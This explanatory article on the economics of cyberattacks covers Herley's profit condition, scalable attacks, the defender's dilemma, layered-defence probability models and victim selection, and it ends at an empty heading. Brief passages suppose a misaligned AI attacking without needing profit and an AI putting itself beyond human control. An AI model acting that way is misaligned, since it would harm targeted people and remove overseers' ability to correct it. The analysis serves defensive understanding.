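# Attacker economics: how cost and profit limit cyberattacks, and whether they would limit a misaligned AI

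## What does it mean for an attack to pay for itself?

Attacker economics is the part of computer security research that studies what an attack costs the attacker and what it brings in. Its central idea, which applies to any crime for money, is that a thief will eventually stop if he spends more on finding victims, breaking into their accounts and collecting the proceeds than he takes from them. Researchers use this to explain why some attacks reach millions of people a day while others that work in demonstrations almost never happen.

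This work starts from a puzzle, which is that people are careless online and mostly come to no harm. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, noted in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that close to two billion people were using the internet and neglecting even basic security measures, yet only a small fraction of them seemed to fall victim each year. The online population has since tripled to about 6.3 billion, according to an International Telecommunication Union estimate reported in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026).

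The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which surveys households in England and Wales about the crimes they have suffered, estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud and 817,000 of computer misuse (hacking and viruses) in the year to June 2026. That is roughly nine frauds and fewer than two computer misuse incidents per hundred people, in a population of about 49 million aged 16 and over. Both numbers had risen over the year, and the first includes frauds that don't involve computers. People have also become more careful than the users Herley described. In the survey for the year to March 2025, ONS found that 82% locked their phone or tablet and 48% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. About half the population still doesn't use two-factor authentication, but far less than half gets hacked. The rate is higher for businesses. A separate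 2025 survey that ONS cites found that one in five had been the victim of at least one cyber crime in the past year.

### One defender and one attacker

Computer security textbooks often begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack and what they can do. In the classic version, a defender, Alice, faces an attacker, Mallory, who tries a list of attacks in turn until one succeeds or the list runs out. The list might include phishing, which means sending messages that appear to come from a bank, an employer or a friend to get a password or persuade the reader to open a harmful file. It might also include an exploit, a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Alice is safe if she blocks every attack on the list, but missing even one lets Mallory in.

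Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, asked what happens to this model when Alice is one of two billion users. If two million people worked as attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, there would be a thousand users for each attacker. No attacker could target a thousand people as patiently as Mallory targets Alice. Most users therefore never face the determined attacker of the textbook, however weak their passwords are. In a talk abstract published by the US National Science Foundation, Herley called it "arithmetically impossible" for all of them to face one. With 6.3 billion users, there would be more than 3,000 for each of the same two million attackers.

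The figure of two million attackers was only illustrative, but the conclusion would hold even with twenty million, since there would still be about 300 users for each attacker. The argument depends more on the assumption that only a person can give a target patient attention. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of one. Where attackers do that, the number of attackers is a poor guide to how many targets receive individual attention.

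Herley also objected to the textbook model on logical grounds. If an incomplete defence is no better than none, then almost every security measure is worthless on its own, and nobody can sensibly call keystroke-recording software a bigger danger than a stranger looking over one's shoulder. New attacks keep appearing, so a complete defence is out of reach, and it is then hard to explain why everyone isn't hacked every day. Herley admitted that this might look like a straw man. No expert really believes that all imperfect effort is wasted, and one popular textbook adds that protection should be proportionate to the value of what it protects. But he complained that such a qualifier leaves unclear when to abandon the strict model and what to use instead.

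People still picture attackers as relentless experts, perhaps partly because of how attacks are reported. Collier and Clayton (2022) observed in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that reports call almost every cybercrime a "sophisticated attack", even when it was ordinary, and they attributed this to the incentives of the people involved.

However, the headcount doesn't show which users do have a Mallory of their own. A central bank probably does, and Herley accepted the strict model for settings that need high assurance. The headcount also doesn't fully explain why careless people escape harm. Defenders they never see may be part of the reason, since mail providers filter out many scams before anyone reads them and banks stop or refund suspicious payments. And a shortage of attackers doesn't protect anyone from an attack that one person can launch at everybody. To work out which attacks an ordinary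 user should expect, Herley looked at what attackers spend and earn.

### The profit condition

When money is the goal, Herley took an attacker to be sufficiently motivated if the attack can be expected to earn more than it costs. As a formula:

*average gain per attack − average cost per attack > 0*

The average gain is calculated over all attacks, including those that fail. The cost includes everything the attacker spends on finding people worth attacking, on servers and software, on the attempts themselves, and on turning access into money. A viable target is one that yields a net gain when attacked, because the attack works and the attacker can collect the proceeds.

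An attack can bring in money and still make a loss. In an invented example, a fraudster spends an hour on each of 1,000 people and values his time at $10 an hour, so the attempts cost him $10,000. Twenty people give away their bank passwords, and he transfers $1,000 from each account. The banks notice and reverse fifteen of the twenty transfers, which leaves him with $5,000. He has therefore lost $5,000, before paying for the list of names, the servers and the helper who moved the money. Each of the five successful thefts looks profitable on its own, because it brought in $1,000 for an hour's work.

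Dinei Florêncio and Herley examined this gap between the single case and the average in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argued that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, and that a scenario in which it works once is no evidence that it is, because someone who attacks in bulk faces the combined effort of all the defenders, not just the weakest.

Herley rejected the objection that computers have made attacks practically free. If an attack cost nothing, he argued, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic. A script that finds victims automatically still needs machines to run on, and it is unclear why it would find dozens of new victims day after day. The attacker must also collect the money, which Herley considered the hard part. He concluded that cost is the main limit on attackers. The spam argument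 shows that the cost is above zero, but not how far above. Spam earns so little per message that a cost of a minute fraction of a cent is enough to hold it back, while the same cost would hardly deter someone with a reliable way into bank accounts.

Competition reduces an attacker's revenue. Independent attackers go after the same victims, and when many of them steal the same kind of thing, its price falls. Herley's 2010 paper gives stolen bank logins and hijacked home computers as examples.

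The condition limits no one if the prize is infinitely valuable or the attack costs exactly nothing. The textbook model then applies again, and Alice cannot neglect any defence. Herley thought it obvious that no gain is ever infinite. That is a safe assumption when the gain is money, but less safe when the attacker has other goals.

### Choosing, breaking in and collecting

A criminal who wants a steady income from attacks has to decide whom to attack, break in, and turn the access into money. Trouble with any of these steps can ruin the business. Herley complained that security research had concentrated on breaking in.

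Choosing victims is difficult because an attacker can't tell from outside who will fall for a trick and who has money he could collect. If he guesses badly, he spends his gains on people who yield nothing. Collecting the money is difficult because a stolen password still has to be turned into cash, and a bank that discovers a fraud can usually reverse the transfer. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them, partly avoids this problem because the victim pays the attacker directly and nobody has to find a buyer for the files. But Herley pointed out that it works best against people who don't keep good backups.

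Defenders can therefore stop a crime by making it unprofitable, not only by making accounts harder to break into. A bank that makes stolen money harder to move protects customers even if their passwords are still weak. Making viable targets harder to tell from the rest also protects them. Herley suggested, for instance, that banks could set up phantom online accounts just to waste the time of people trying to guess passwords.

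### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

How many people an attacker can afford to reach depends on how the cost grows. In a scalable attack the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, so that doubling the number adds very little:

*cost of attacking 2N people ≪ 2 × cost of attacking N people*

In ordinary email phishing, for example, once the sender has the infrastructure, sending ten million messages costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news report on Herley's 2010 paper.

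A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. One example is guessing a password from the name of the owner's dog. This is easy to do to a neighbour, but doing it to a million strangers means finding out the names of a million dogs, which, as Florêncio and Herley remarked, costs far more than the information is worth. Most types of attack are non-scalable, although the ones people see every day are scalable.

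On the same budget, an attacker can reach far more people with spam than by working on each victim individually. In a 2008 experiment, researchers took over part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and used some of its messages to advertise a fake online pharmacy they had set up. ITPro's *Researchers hijack Storm botnet for spam study* reported that 350 million messages over 26 days produced 28 sales at an average of about $100. This works out to one sale per 12.5 million messages and total revenue of about $2,800. Herley assumed that a spammer with these results just breaks even, so the campaign also costs $2,800. At the minimum wage, that would pay for one hour of work on each of 386 people.

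Tailored attacks succeed more often. Herley cited an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing messages and 72% fell for messages tailored to them. That makes the targeted attacker four and a half times as effective, but the spammer sends some 900,000 messages for each person she can work on. This estimate uses an assumed break-even cost and sales from a single botnet, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, she would still be far behind. She cannot make a living from a better success rate alone, so she has to find people from whom she can take much more than the average. Such people are scarce. Fewer than 2% of people in the United States had above-average wealth, according to Herley's 2010 abstract. The rest are not worth her time, and many of them escape harm for that reason, whether or not their passwords are good.

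Scalable attacks have weaknesses too. Writing to millions of people alerts defenders and shows rival criminals what works. Herley used the distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks to argue that everyone needs protection against the scalable ones, because they reach everyone. He argued that people might be able to neglect non-scalable attacks whose viable targets are rare, hard to recognise or hard to turn into money.

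Many real crimes mix the two kinds. The Nigerian prince scam starts with a mass mailing, but the scammer must then do the slow work of persuading each person who answers. The boundary also depends on technology. Herley calculated that personalising each message in the Storm campaign would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of a message, which rules out human work. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) note in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* that Herley's conclusion against personalised mass attacks may no longer hold now that AI can do the personalising.

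### Attackers who want something other than money

All of this concerns people who attack for profit. States break into networks to spy or sabotage, activists to embarrass an opponent or publicise a cause, and curious people to find out whether they can. Many of these attackers are done once they get in, and they don't have to collect any money.

Herley's example was the attack on Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, which worked as vandalism but made little sense as a business. After several hours, the attackers got into a Twitter account and an iTunes account and wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly, and he thought he was lucky because they could have used his email to get into his bank account. Herley thought Honan was almost certainly wrong about this, because anyone who tried to make money from the same access would probably have been disappointed.

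Attackers of this kind still have limited time, staff and funds, so costs matter to them too. But nobody can infer from a poor return that they will leave a target alone. Herley left open which targets they threaten most, as a question for later research. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might resemble these attackers. It could use money, for instance to pay for computing power, without money being its aim. Whether it would have to earn back the cost of an attack would depend on its goals and on who was paying for the computers it ran on.

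## Does an attacker need only one hole?

Computer security professionals often say that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. If that were true for every internet user, the average earnings of an attack would hardly matter, because any gap in a user's defences would eventually let an attacker in.

The idea that an attacker needs to succeed only once came from outside computing. After the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel in Brighton in 1984 and failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, it announced that it had to be lucky only once, whereas she would have to be lucky always. Computer scientists made the same idea a design rule. Herley quotes Fred Schneider, who wrote that a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, even those its defender doesn't know about. Herley also cites a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration",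 under which the defender must expect an intruder to use any available way in.

Practitioners call this imbalance the defender's dilemma. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intrusions, wrote that an intruder needs to take over only one machine in a company, because in most companies the intruder can then quickly take over the rest.

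### One valuable target and a patient attacker

The saying is most convincing when an attacker wants one particular thing and will keep trying until he gets it. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), first released by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin in 2011, describes groups like this. They are well funded and trained, and they spend years trying to get into networks that hold sensitive economic or military information. Some of them took rocket designs from NASA without anyone noticing at the time. A group that wants those designs can't get them from a random internet user, so it has a reason to keep trying when it meets a good defence.

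Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that an attacker with few resources can beat a defender with many, because the attacker needs only one software flaw and the defender has to find that same one. Suppose a large program contains a million flaws, all equally hard to find. In a year, the defenders find and fix 10,000 of them, and the attacker finds one. The chance that the defenders have fixed the attacker's flaw is only 1%. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and both sides tend to find the easy ones first, so the real chance is probably higher. But the defenders would still need to find far more flaws than the attacker to be safe.

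Both arguments hold even if the attacker isn't a genius, but he must care about one target and be able to afford the search. Most people who steal from internet users don't work like that.

### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Whether one gap ruins a defence depends on how different people's efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian built on Jack Hirshleifer's work on public goods to distinguish three cases, which he illustrated with a walled city. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, the city has a weakest-link defence, which depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it has a best-shot defence, which depends on the most diligent builder. If the wall's strength depends on all the work put into it, the defence is one of total effort, which Florêncio and Herley call sum-of-effort.

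Suppose three builders work on a defence for two, five and eight hours. The defence is worth two hours of work in the weakest-link case, eight in the best-shot case and fifteen in the total-effort case. An extra hour from the builder who worked eight does nothing for a weakest-link defence, but it helps in the other two cases.

Varian was mainly interested in who does the work. When security depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work and the others rely on them. When it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level for everyone. Adding people therefore makes a total-effort defence more reliable and a weakest-link defence less reliable. A software company might therefore hire fewer but better programmers, because any of them can introduce a serious flaw, and more testers, because the flaws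 they find add up.

The maxim treats security as a weakest-link problem. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley argued that this is wrong for someone who attacks a whole population, because his income depends on how everybody in it behaves. According to an attendee's notes on their 2011 conference talk, published on rud.is, they replaced the single user and single attacker with a population of each. The profit condition then applies to all of an attacker's targets together. One careless user adds very little to his income, and escapes if the attack as a whole is unprofitable.

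### A million dogs

In the dog's-name example, a bank customer uses her dog's name as her password, and a neighbour learns it for free when he hears her call the dog. If he can move $1,000 out of her account without the bank noticing, he gains $1,000. Considered alone, this case makes the password look disastrous.

The same idea can lose money in a larger attack, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose a thief tries it on a million strangers. He pays helpers $12 an hour to find the name of each stranger's dog, which takes ten minutes, so each name costs $2 and the million cost $2 million. One person in a hundred uses the name as a bank password, which gives him access to 10,000 accounts. The banks reverse nine out of ten transfers, and he keeps $1,000 from each of the remaining 1,000 accounts. That adds up to $1 million, which is $1 million less than he spent.

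The attacker could have stolen $1,000 from each of a thousand people in that population for $2 worth of work per person, but he also had to spend $2 worth of work on each of the other 999,000. Florêncio and Herley point out that many attacks can't be made profitable even when many profitable targets exist. The careless customers were protected because few others used their dogs' names as passwords and because the banks reversed nine transfers in ten. The attacker would have broken even if twice as many people had used their dogs' names, or if the banks had reversed only eight transfers in ten.

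That protection depends on how much the attack costs and earns. If software could find the names for two cents each, the research would cost $20,000 and the thief would earn $980,000. He could also skip the research and try a few popular dog names on every account, although banks make this less effective by locking accounts after several wrong guesses. Florêncio and Herley showed that a weak password doesn't by itself make a crime profitable, but the password may still be vulnerable to a cheaper version of the attack, or to a neighbour who knows the dog's name.

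The sum-of-effort argument is also about separate people with separate accounts. The employees of one company share a network, and an intruder who fools one of them may be able to reach what all the others protect. The company may therefore have a weakest-link defence against the initial break-in, but an intruder who gets in usually has more work to do.

### An intrusion takes several steps

Military planners call the steps from finding a target to striking it a "kill chain." Hutchins and colleagues applied the term to network intrusions, which they divided into seven phases. The intruders research the target, prepare a harmful file, deliver it (by email, for instance), and get it to run by exploiting a software flaw or a person. They then install something that keeps them inside and open a channel for controlling the machine. Only after that can they copy or damage what they came for. If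 the defenders stop any one phase, that attempt fails.

Within a single attempt, the attacker has to succeed at every step, which reverses the maxim. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such attackers have "no inherent advantage" over defenders. They also thought persistence could hurt the attacker, because each attempt gives defenders something to study.

In their illustration, one group tries three times in seven months. In December the defenders recognise the harmful file and block its delivery. They study it and find that it used a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. In March the group uses the same zero-day but changes the packaging and the delivery route, which gets it past the defences that worked in December, but another defence stops it. By June the defenders have used what they learned to place defences at most of the phases. New tools and servers for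 each attempt would be expensive, and Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders have to reuse some of them for an intrusion to be economical. If the group reuses a server that the defenders recognise, a costly zero-day can be wasted.

The illustration shows how the method should work but doesn't show how often it does. The claim about advantage also goes too far, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one attempt to get all the way through, so the defender has to break the chain every time.

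Bejtlich made a related point about detection, which he called the intruder's dilemma. An intruder leaves many traces, and the defender has to notice only one of them to start an investigation. If each of ten actions has a 10% chance of giving the intruder away, the chance that somebody notices at least one is 65%. The chance grows as the intruder spreads to more machines. But defenders have to be able to see the traces, and Bejtlich's blog, TaoSecurity, notes that security teams often don't own the computers they would need to watch.

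An intruder can also make detection harder by leaving early or taking less. Bejtlich accepted this in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), but counted the intruder's restraint as good for the defence because it limits what the intruder achieves. That seems right if the intruder wants to copy a company's entire archive, but the limit helps the defence little if he needs only one small file, such as an encryption key.

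In *C2*, a post to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) wrote that attackers can't put equal effort into every way of breaking in, staying in and controlling machines, so they prefer techniques that work in the most situations. He thought this was as true of state-linked groups as of criminals who spread harmful software widely. A defender who blocks the common techniques still leaves other ways in, but an attacker has to spend resources developing them. Some practitioners reject altogether the maxim that an attacker needs only one hole. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* complains that the people who cite it have often never investigated an intrusion.

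### Many attempts against several defences

A short formula combines the two sides of this dispute: the attacker must get through every defence in an attempt, but needs only one attempt to succeed. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, used it to study what happens when attacks become much more numerous. Let *p* be the chance that one defence fails against a given attempt, *n* the number of defences, and *N* the number of attempts. An attempt gets through only if all *n* defences fail, which has probability *p^n*. The defenders stop it with probability 1 − *p^n*, and they stop all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p^n*)^*N*. The chance *L* that at least one gets through is therefore:

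*L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N*

With four defences that each fail one time in ten, a single attempt succeeds one time in 10,000. The chance that the attacker has got in is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and about 63% after 10,000. An attacker who can keep trying forever will eventually succeed, as the maxim implies. But each added defence of the same quality offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, so a fifth would bring the risk from 10,000 attempts back down to about 10%.

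Lohn found that the same holds for much weaker defences. If each defence fails 43% of the time, ten are enough to keep the risk from five attempts at one in a thousand. By the formula, keeping it there against five million attempts would take about 27 defences. Lohn describes such increases as relatively small, and they are small compared with a millionfold increase in attacks. But 17 more defences would be a lot for most organisations to buy and run, and Lohn notes that defences can slow down work and annoy users.

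The calculation also assumes that the defences fail independently of one another. In practice, a stolen administrator's password may get an intruder past several at once. If all four defences in the first example shared a weakness that let through one attempt in a hundred, the attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through within only 100 attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. Worms and botnets make huge numbers of attempts, but they repeat the same technique, and a target that withstands it once will usually withstand it every time. Ten thousand copies of one attack may count as little more than one attempt in the formula. Lohn studies large values of *N* because AI could make each attempt different.

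For now, a different attempt usually costs more than a repeated one, because somebody has to develop a new tool or find a new approach. Suppose each different attempt costs $50. If one in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker would spend an average of $500,000 to get in, and a fifth defence would raise that to $5 million. A thief who hopes to take $100,000 has no reason to try, but a government that wants a rival's weapon designs might consider either sum a small price.

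#### When the attacker learns

An attacker who makes progress with each failure needs far fewer attempts. Lohn also considered one who, having once beaten a defence, can beat it every time from then on. On average this attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times at each defence, so the total is:

*n(1 − p)/p*

For the four defences in the example, that is 36 failures, compared with roughly 10,000 attempts if the attacker had to beat all four afresh each time. In this case the maxim looks much stronger, and adding defences helps much less, since a fifth would add only nine more failures.

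Detection can still stop him. If the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, he has only about a 16% chance of making 36 attempts unnoticed. Lohn assumes that defenders who notice him remove him and repair everything he has broken, so he has to start again. Under that assumption, 15 defences that each take an average of 20 attempts to break would hold the risk from 100,000 separate attackers below 5%. Doubling the number of defences or the chance of detection would reduce that risk to roughly one in 100 million.

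Real defenders don't always find everything an intruder has broken, and missing something could make the result much worse. On the other hand, Lohn leaves out that fixing a flaw after one attack also stops every other attacker who was relying on it.

The attacker's chances also depend on his speed. If he takes as long to pass a defence as the defenders take, on average, to notice him, he has a 37% chance of passing it unnoticed, and about one chance in 22,000 of passing ten such defences unnoticed. If he becomes twice as fast and the defenders don't, his chance of passing all ten rises to about one in 150. Defenders can lower his chances by slowing him down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Many attackers already work more slowly than they could, because working fast sets off alarms.

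### Waiting to see what the attacker does

Even if attackers always find the weakest link, a defender doesn't have to repair every link in advance. In Böhme and Moore's (2010) "iterated weakest link" model, it can be rational to leave some gaps open and wait.

In the model, a defender protects something valuable against a list of possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows these costs. In every round, the attacker picks the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked and carries it out only if it would be profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can block it before the next round.

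In Böhme and Moore's main example, there are 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack costs the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. A defender who knows all this buys eleven defences, leaves the other fourteen holes open, and suffers no attacks. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the remaining attacks are unprofitable, since even the cheapest of them would cost $26,000 to earn $25,000.

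Uncertainty about the attacker's costs changes the best strategy, as the results show:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if the defender can buy only at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
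| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defences later buys nine, while one who has only one chance to buy chooses twelve. The defender who can add more later suffers more attacks but gets a better return on security spending, 52.8% compared with 31.2%, because it learns from the attacks which defences are worth having. With high uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance buys nothing, because the money would probably go on the wrong defences. Being able to respond later makes it worth buying some.

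Böhme and Moore conclude that a reported breach may be a side effect of a sensible strategy rather than a sign of incompetence. They cite British banks, which introduced PINs, saw card fraud move to less protected kinds of payment, and then began to protect those too. The model leaves out harm to other people, so a company's best strategy may still be bad for its customers. Waiting also makes sense only if the defender can survive the first attack and learn from it. In the example, an attack destroys one fortieth of the asset's value. An attack that destroyed all of it would leave no later round in which to use the lesson.

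### When one success is enough

The maxim that an attacker needs only one hole is closest to true when a defender has something that a particular attacker wants and can't get elsewhere. The attacker must also be able to keep trying, either because the prize is worth more than all the attempts cost together or because nobody expects him to earn the money back. And each failure must not set him back much. If the defenders throw him out and repair the damage every time, he may never get far enough to succeed.

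An attacker's chance of success depends greatly on how many defences the attack must beat. Lohn mentions web services that anyone on the internet can reach, where an attack may meet only one or two defences. If a single defence fails one time in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

Finally, the successful attack has to do permanent harm before anyone can respond. A bank can reverse a transfer, but an intelligence agency can't take back a list of informants that a rival has copied. If an AI put itself beyond human control even once, people might not be able to undo that either. The agency should worry about every hole it can find. The woman who used her dog's name as her password should probably change it too, mainly because her neighbour could guess it.

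## How do attackers choose victims, and why do some scams look absurd?

The thief who looked up the names of a million dogs lost money because he couldn't tell which thousand bank customers were worth attacking. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), compared this problem to a doctor's decision about which patients need surgery. The doctor may operate on a healthy patient or leave a sick one untreated, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Similarly, an attacker may spend effort on someone who yields nothing, which is a false positive, or pass over someone who would have paid.

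An attacker can't pick profitable victims just by knowing who is rich. Anyone can look up the world's richest people, but few thieves could get money out of them and keep it. The attacker has to guess from clues such as a person's address, job and accounts, and he learns whether he guessed right only by trying the attack.

### When it pays to attack everyone

Herley's model describes a population of *N* people in which a share *d*, the density, are viable targets. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain *G*, and attacking anyone else loses the cost *C*. Let *tp* (for true positives) be the share of viable people whom the attacker chooses to attack, and *fp* (for false positives) the share of non-viable people whom he attacks by mistake. His expected return is then:

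*(d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N*

The first part is what he gains from viable targets, and the second is what he wastes on the rest. If he attacks everyone, both *tp* and *fp* equal 1, so he makes a profit when *d · G* is greater than *(1 − d) · C*. This rearranges to:

*d > C / (G + C)*

If 1% of people are viable targets, an attacker profits only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Bulk email easily meets this condition, but an attack that takes an hour of work per person rarely does. Attacking people at random doesn't help, because the same proportion of them would be viable.

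### Working down a list

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone might score each person using the clues he has and start with the highest scorers. People who would be profitable to attack are more common among high scorers than low scorers, but some of them score low, and some unprofitable targets score high.

His progress down the list can be plotted as what engineers call an ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The horizontal axis shows *fp*, the share of non-viable people he has attacked so far, and the vertical axis shows *tp*, the share of viable people. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where he has attacked nobody, to the top right, where he has attacked everybody. If his scores were worthless, it would be a straight diagonal line, because he would get through both groups at the same rate. If they are any good, the curve climbs steeply at first and flattens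 as he runs out of good prospects.

The curve that Herley used for most of his examples describes an attacker who is quite a good judge of people. Given one viable and one non-viable person picked at random, he would score the viable one higher 90% of the time. If he stops early, he will have attacked 34% of viable people and only 1.3% of the others, which is 26 percentage points of the viable group for each point of the non-viable group. If he continues until he has attacked 81.8% of viable people, he will also have attacked 18.2% of the others. In this second stretch, he reaches fewer than three points of the viable group for each point of the non-viable group.

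To see where he should stop, suppose he goes a little further down the list, raising *tp* by a small amount Δ*tp* and *fp* by Δ*fp*. He gains *d* · Δ*tp* · *G* and loses *(1 − d)* · Δ*fp* · *C* for each person in the population. It is worth continuing as long as the gain is larger than the loss. He makes the most money by stopping when they are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is:

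*Δtp / Δfp = ((1 − d) / d) · (C / G)*

Some viable targets remain below this point, but he would lose more on their neighbours in the list than he would gain from them. The slope rises when viable targets are rarer or when attacks cost more relative to the gain. Since the curve is steepest at the start, a higher slope means he stops sooner. Whenever attacking everyone would lose money, the formula gives a slope above 1, and on this curve the attacker then leaves at least 18.2% of viable targets alone.

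### Rare victims

In Herley's worked example, the gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. The table shows the effect of reducing the density of viable targets from one in ten to one in a hundred. Its profit figures are for a population of one million, with an invented cost of $10 and gain of $90 that keep Herley's ratio.

| | One in 10 viable | One in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at which the attacker stops | 1 | 11 |
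| Viable people attacked | 81.8% | 34% |
| Non-viable people attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Whole population attacked | 24.6% | 1.63% |
| Whole population who become victims | 8.18% | 0.34% |
| Profit | $5.7 million | $0.18 million |
| Profit from attacking everyone | $0 | −$9 million |

The density of viable targets falls tenfold, but the number of victims falls about 24-fold because the attacker has to be choosier and goes after a smaller share of those targets. Two thirds of the people he could have robbed at a profit escape because picking them out would cost too much.

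The effect grows as viable targets get rarer. Herley also considered an attacker who judges correctly 95% of the time and gains 20 times as much from a success as he loses from a failure. This attacker would target 68% of viable people when they make up 1% of the population, 30% at 0.1%, 6.5% at 0.01% and 0.6% at 0.001%. In a population of one million, that means 6,830 victims at 1%, about 300 at 0.1%, six or seven at 0.01% and usually none at 0.001%.

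According to the paper's abstract, a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. In the model, this happens only where there were hardly any victims to begin with. For example, with a gain of 100 times the cost and the 90% judge, a fall in density from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number of victims in a population of 200 million from about four to practically none.

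In this model, the number of victims falls at least as fast as the density of viable people, whatever the shape of the curve. How much faster it falls depends on the shape. Herley assumed that the scores of viable and non-viable people follow bell curves of the same width, so the attacker can never be quite sure that anyone is viable. If viable people had an unmistakable sign, he could attack most of them however rare they were.

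Cheaper attacks have the opposite effect. If each failed attack in the one-in-100 example cost a tenth as much and the gain stayed the same, the attacker would stop at a slope of 1.1 and go after about 80% of viable people instead of 34%. People who had been safe only because they were hard to pick out would become victims, even though neither their defences nor the attacker's judgement had changed.

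### Twenty small groups instead of one large one

By the same arithmetic, a population is safer when its members are vulnerable to different attacks. If 10,000 people in a million are viable targets for one kind of attack, the attacker finds 3,400 of them, as in the example above. If those 10,000 are instead divided equally among 20 kinds of attack, each kind works on only 500 people. The density of viable targets for each kind falls to a twentieth, so the required slope rises from 11 to 220. On Herley's curve, the attacker then goes after only 1.96% of viable people, which gives 196 victims from all 20 attacks together. That is about a seventeenth as many victims, although the same number of people are vulnerable.

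Herley considered an extreme case in which everyone is vulnerable to some attack. If there are 10,000 kinds of attack, and each works on one person in 10,000, fewer than 1% of people become victims. He concluded that having different weaknesses across the population matters more than making each person strong.

This works only if the attacker has to pay separately for each kind of attack. If he could try all 20 on the same person for little more than the cost of one, or cheaply find out which one would work, the 20 small groups would become one large group again. A company whose staff all use different software is harder to attack in bulk, but less so if the intruder has a tool that checks for every known flaw at once.

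### Learning to recognise rare victims

An attacker could escape these limits by getting much better at recognizing viable targets, but this is hardest when such targets are rare, as Herley explained in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Suppose that when one person in 100 is viable, 90% of the people who show certain clues are viable. If only one in 100,000 is viable, the same clues will be wrong far more often, because many more non-viable people will show them for each viable person who does. The article gives the chance of success as 0.09%, using an approximation that doesn't hold for probabilities as high as 90%. The exact calculation gives about 0.9%, so the attacker would still be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

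If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he has to find clues that are about 500 times more common among viable targets than among other people. For comparison, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives figures for mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 6.5% of healthy women. Even after decades of research and millions of examples, a positive result is only 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among healthy women. The comparison is slightly unfair to the attacker, because a doctor has to find nearly every cancer while an attacker can ignore most viable targets, though he earns less as he ignores more of them.

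Attackers need examples to get better at recognising viable victims. Herley estimated that an attacker might need hundreds of known victims to learn to judge correctly 99% of the time. Non-viable people are easy to find, but when viable ones are rare, the attacker can't find hundreds of them without already being good at recognising them, which Herley called a Catch-22. An attacker can learn from each success where victims are common, but has little need to improve there.

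Scientists and doctors get round such problems by pooling their data. Herley thought criminals were unlikely to do so because they compete for the same victims, but they can also buy the knowledge from someone else. According to the US Department of Justice, the marketing company Epsilon used data modelling to identify the consumers most likely to respond to its clients' offers, and it admitted that from 2008 to 2017 some employees knowingly sold lists of these consumers to clients engaged in fraud. AARP, the American association for older people, reported in *Big Data Firm Helped Fraudsters Pull Off Sweepstakes, Astrology Scams* that the lists covered more than 30 million consumers and that some of the data had come from other fraudulent clients, so Epsilon was pooling fraudsters' experience for them. A jury later convicted two former managers of fraud and conspiracy (Department of Justice,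 *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*).

These frauds went out by post, and every letter cost money to print and send, so a good list was worth paying for. The case shows that an individual attacker doesn't have to collect the examples himself, and that an ordinary marketing firm may already have most of them. Somebody still had to collect them, so the case doesn't refute the Catch-22. People who have paid one scammer are especially easy to select from such lists. Herley noted that they may be good targets for a second scam that offers to recover the money they lost in the first.

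### Going broke before the first success

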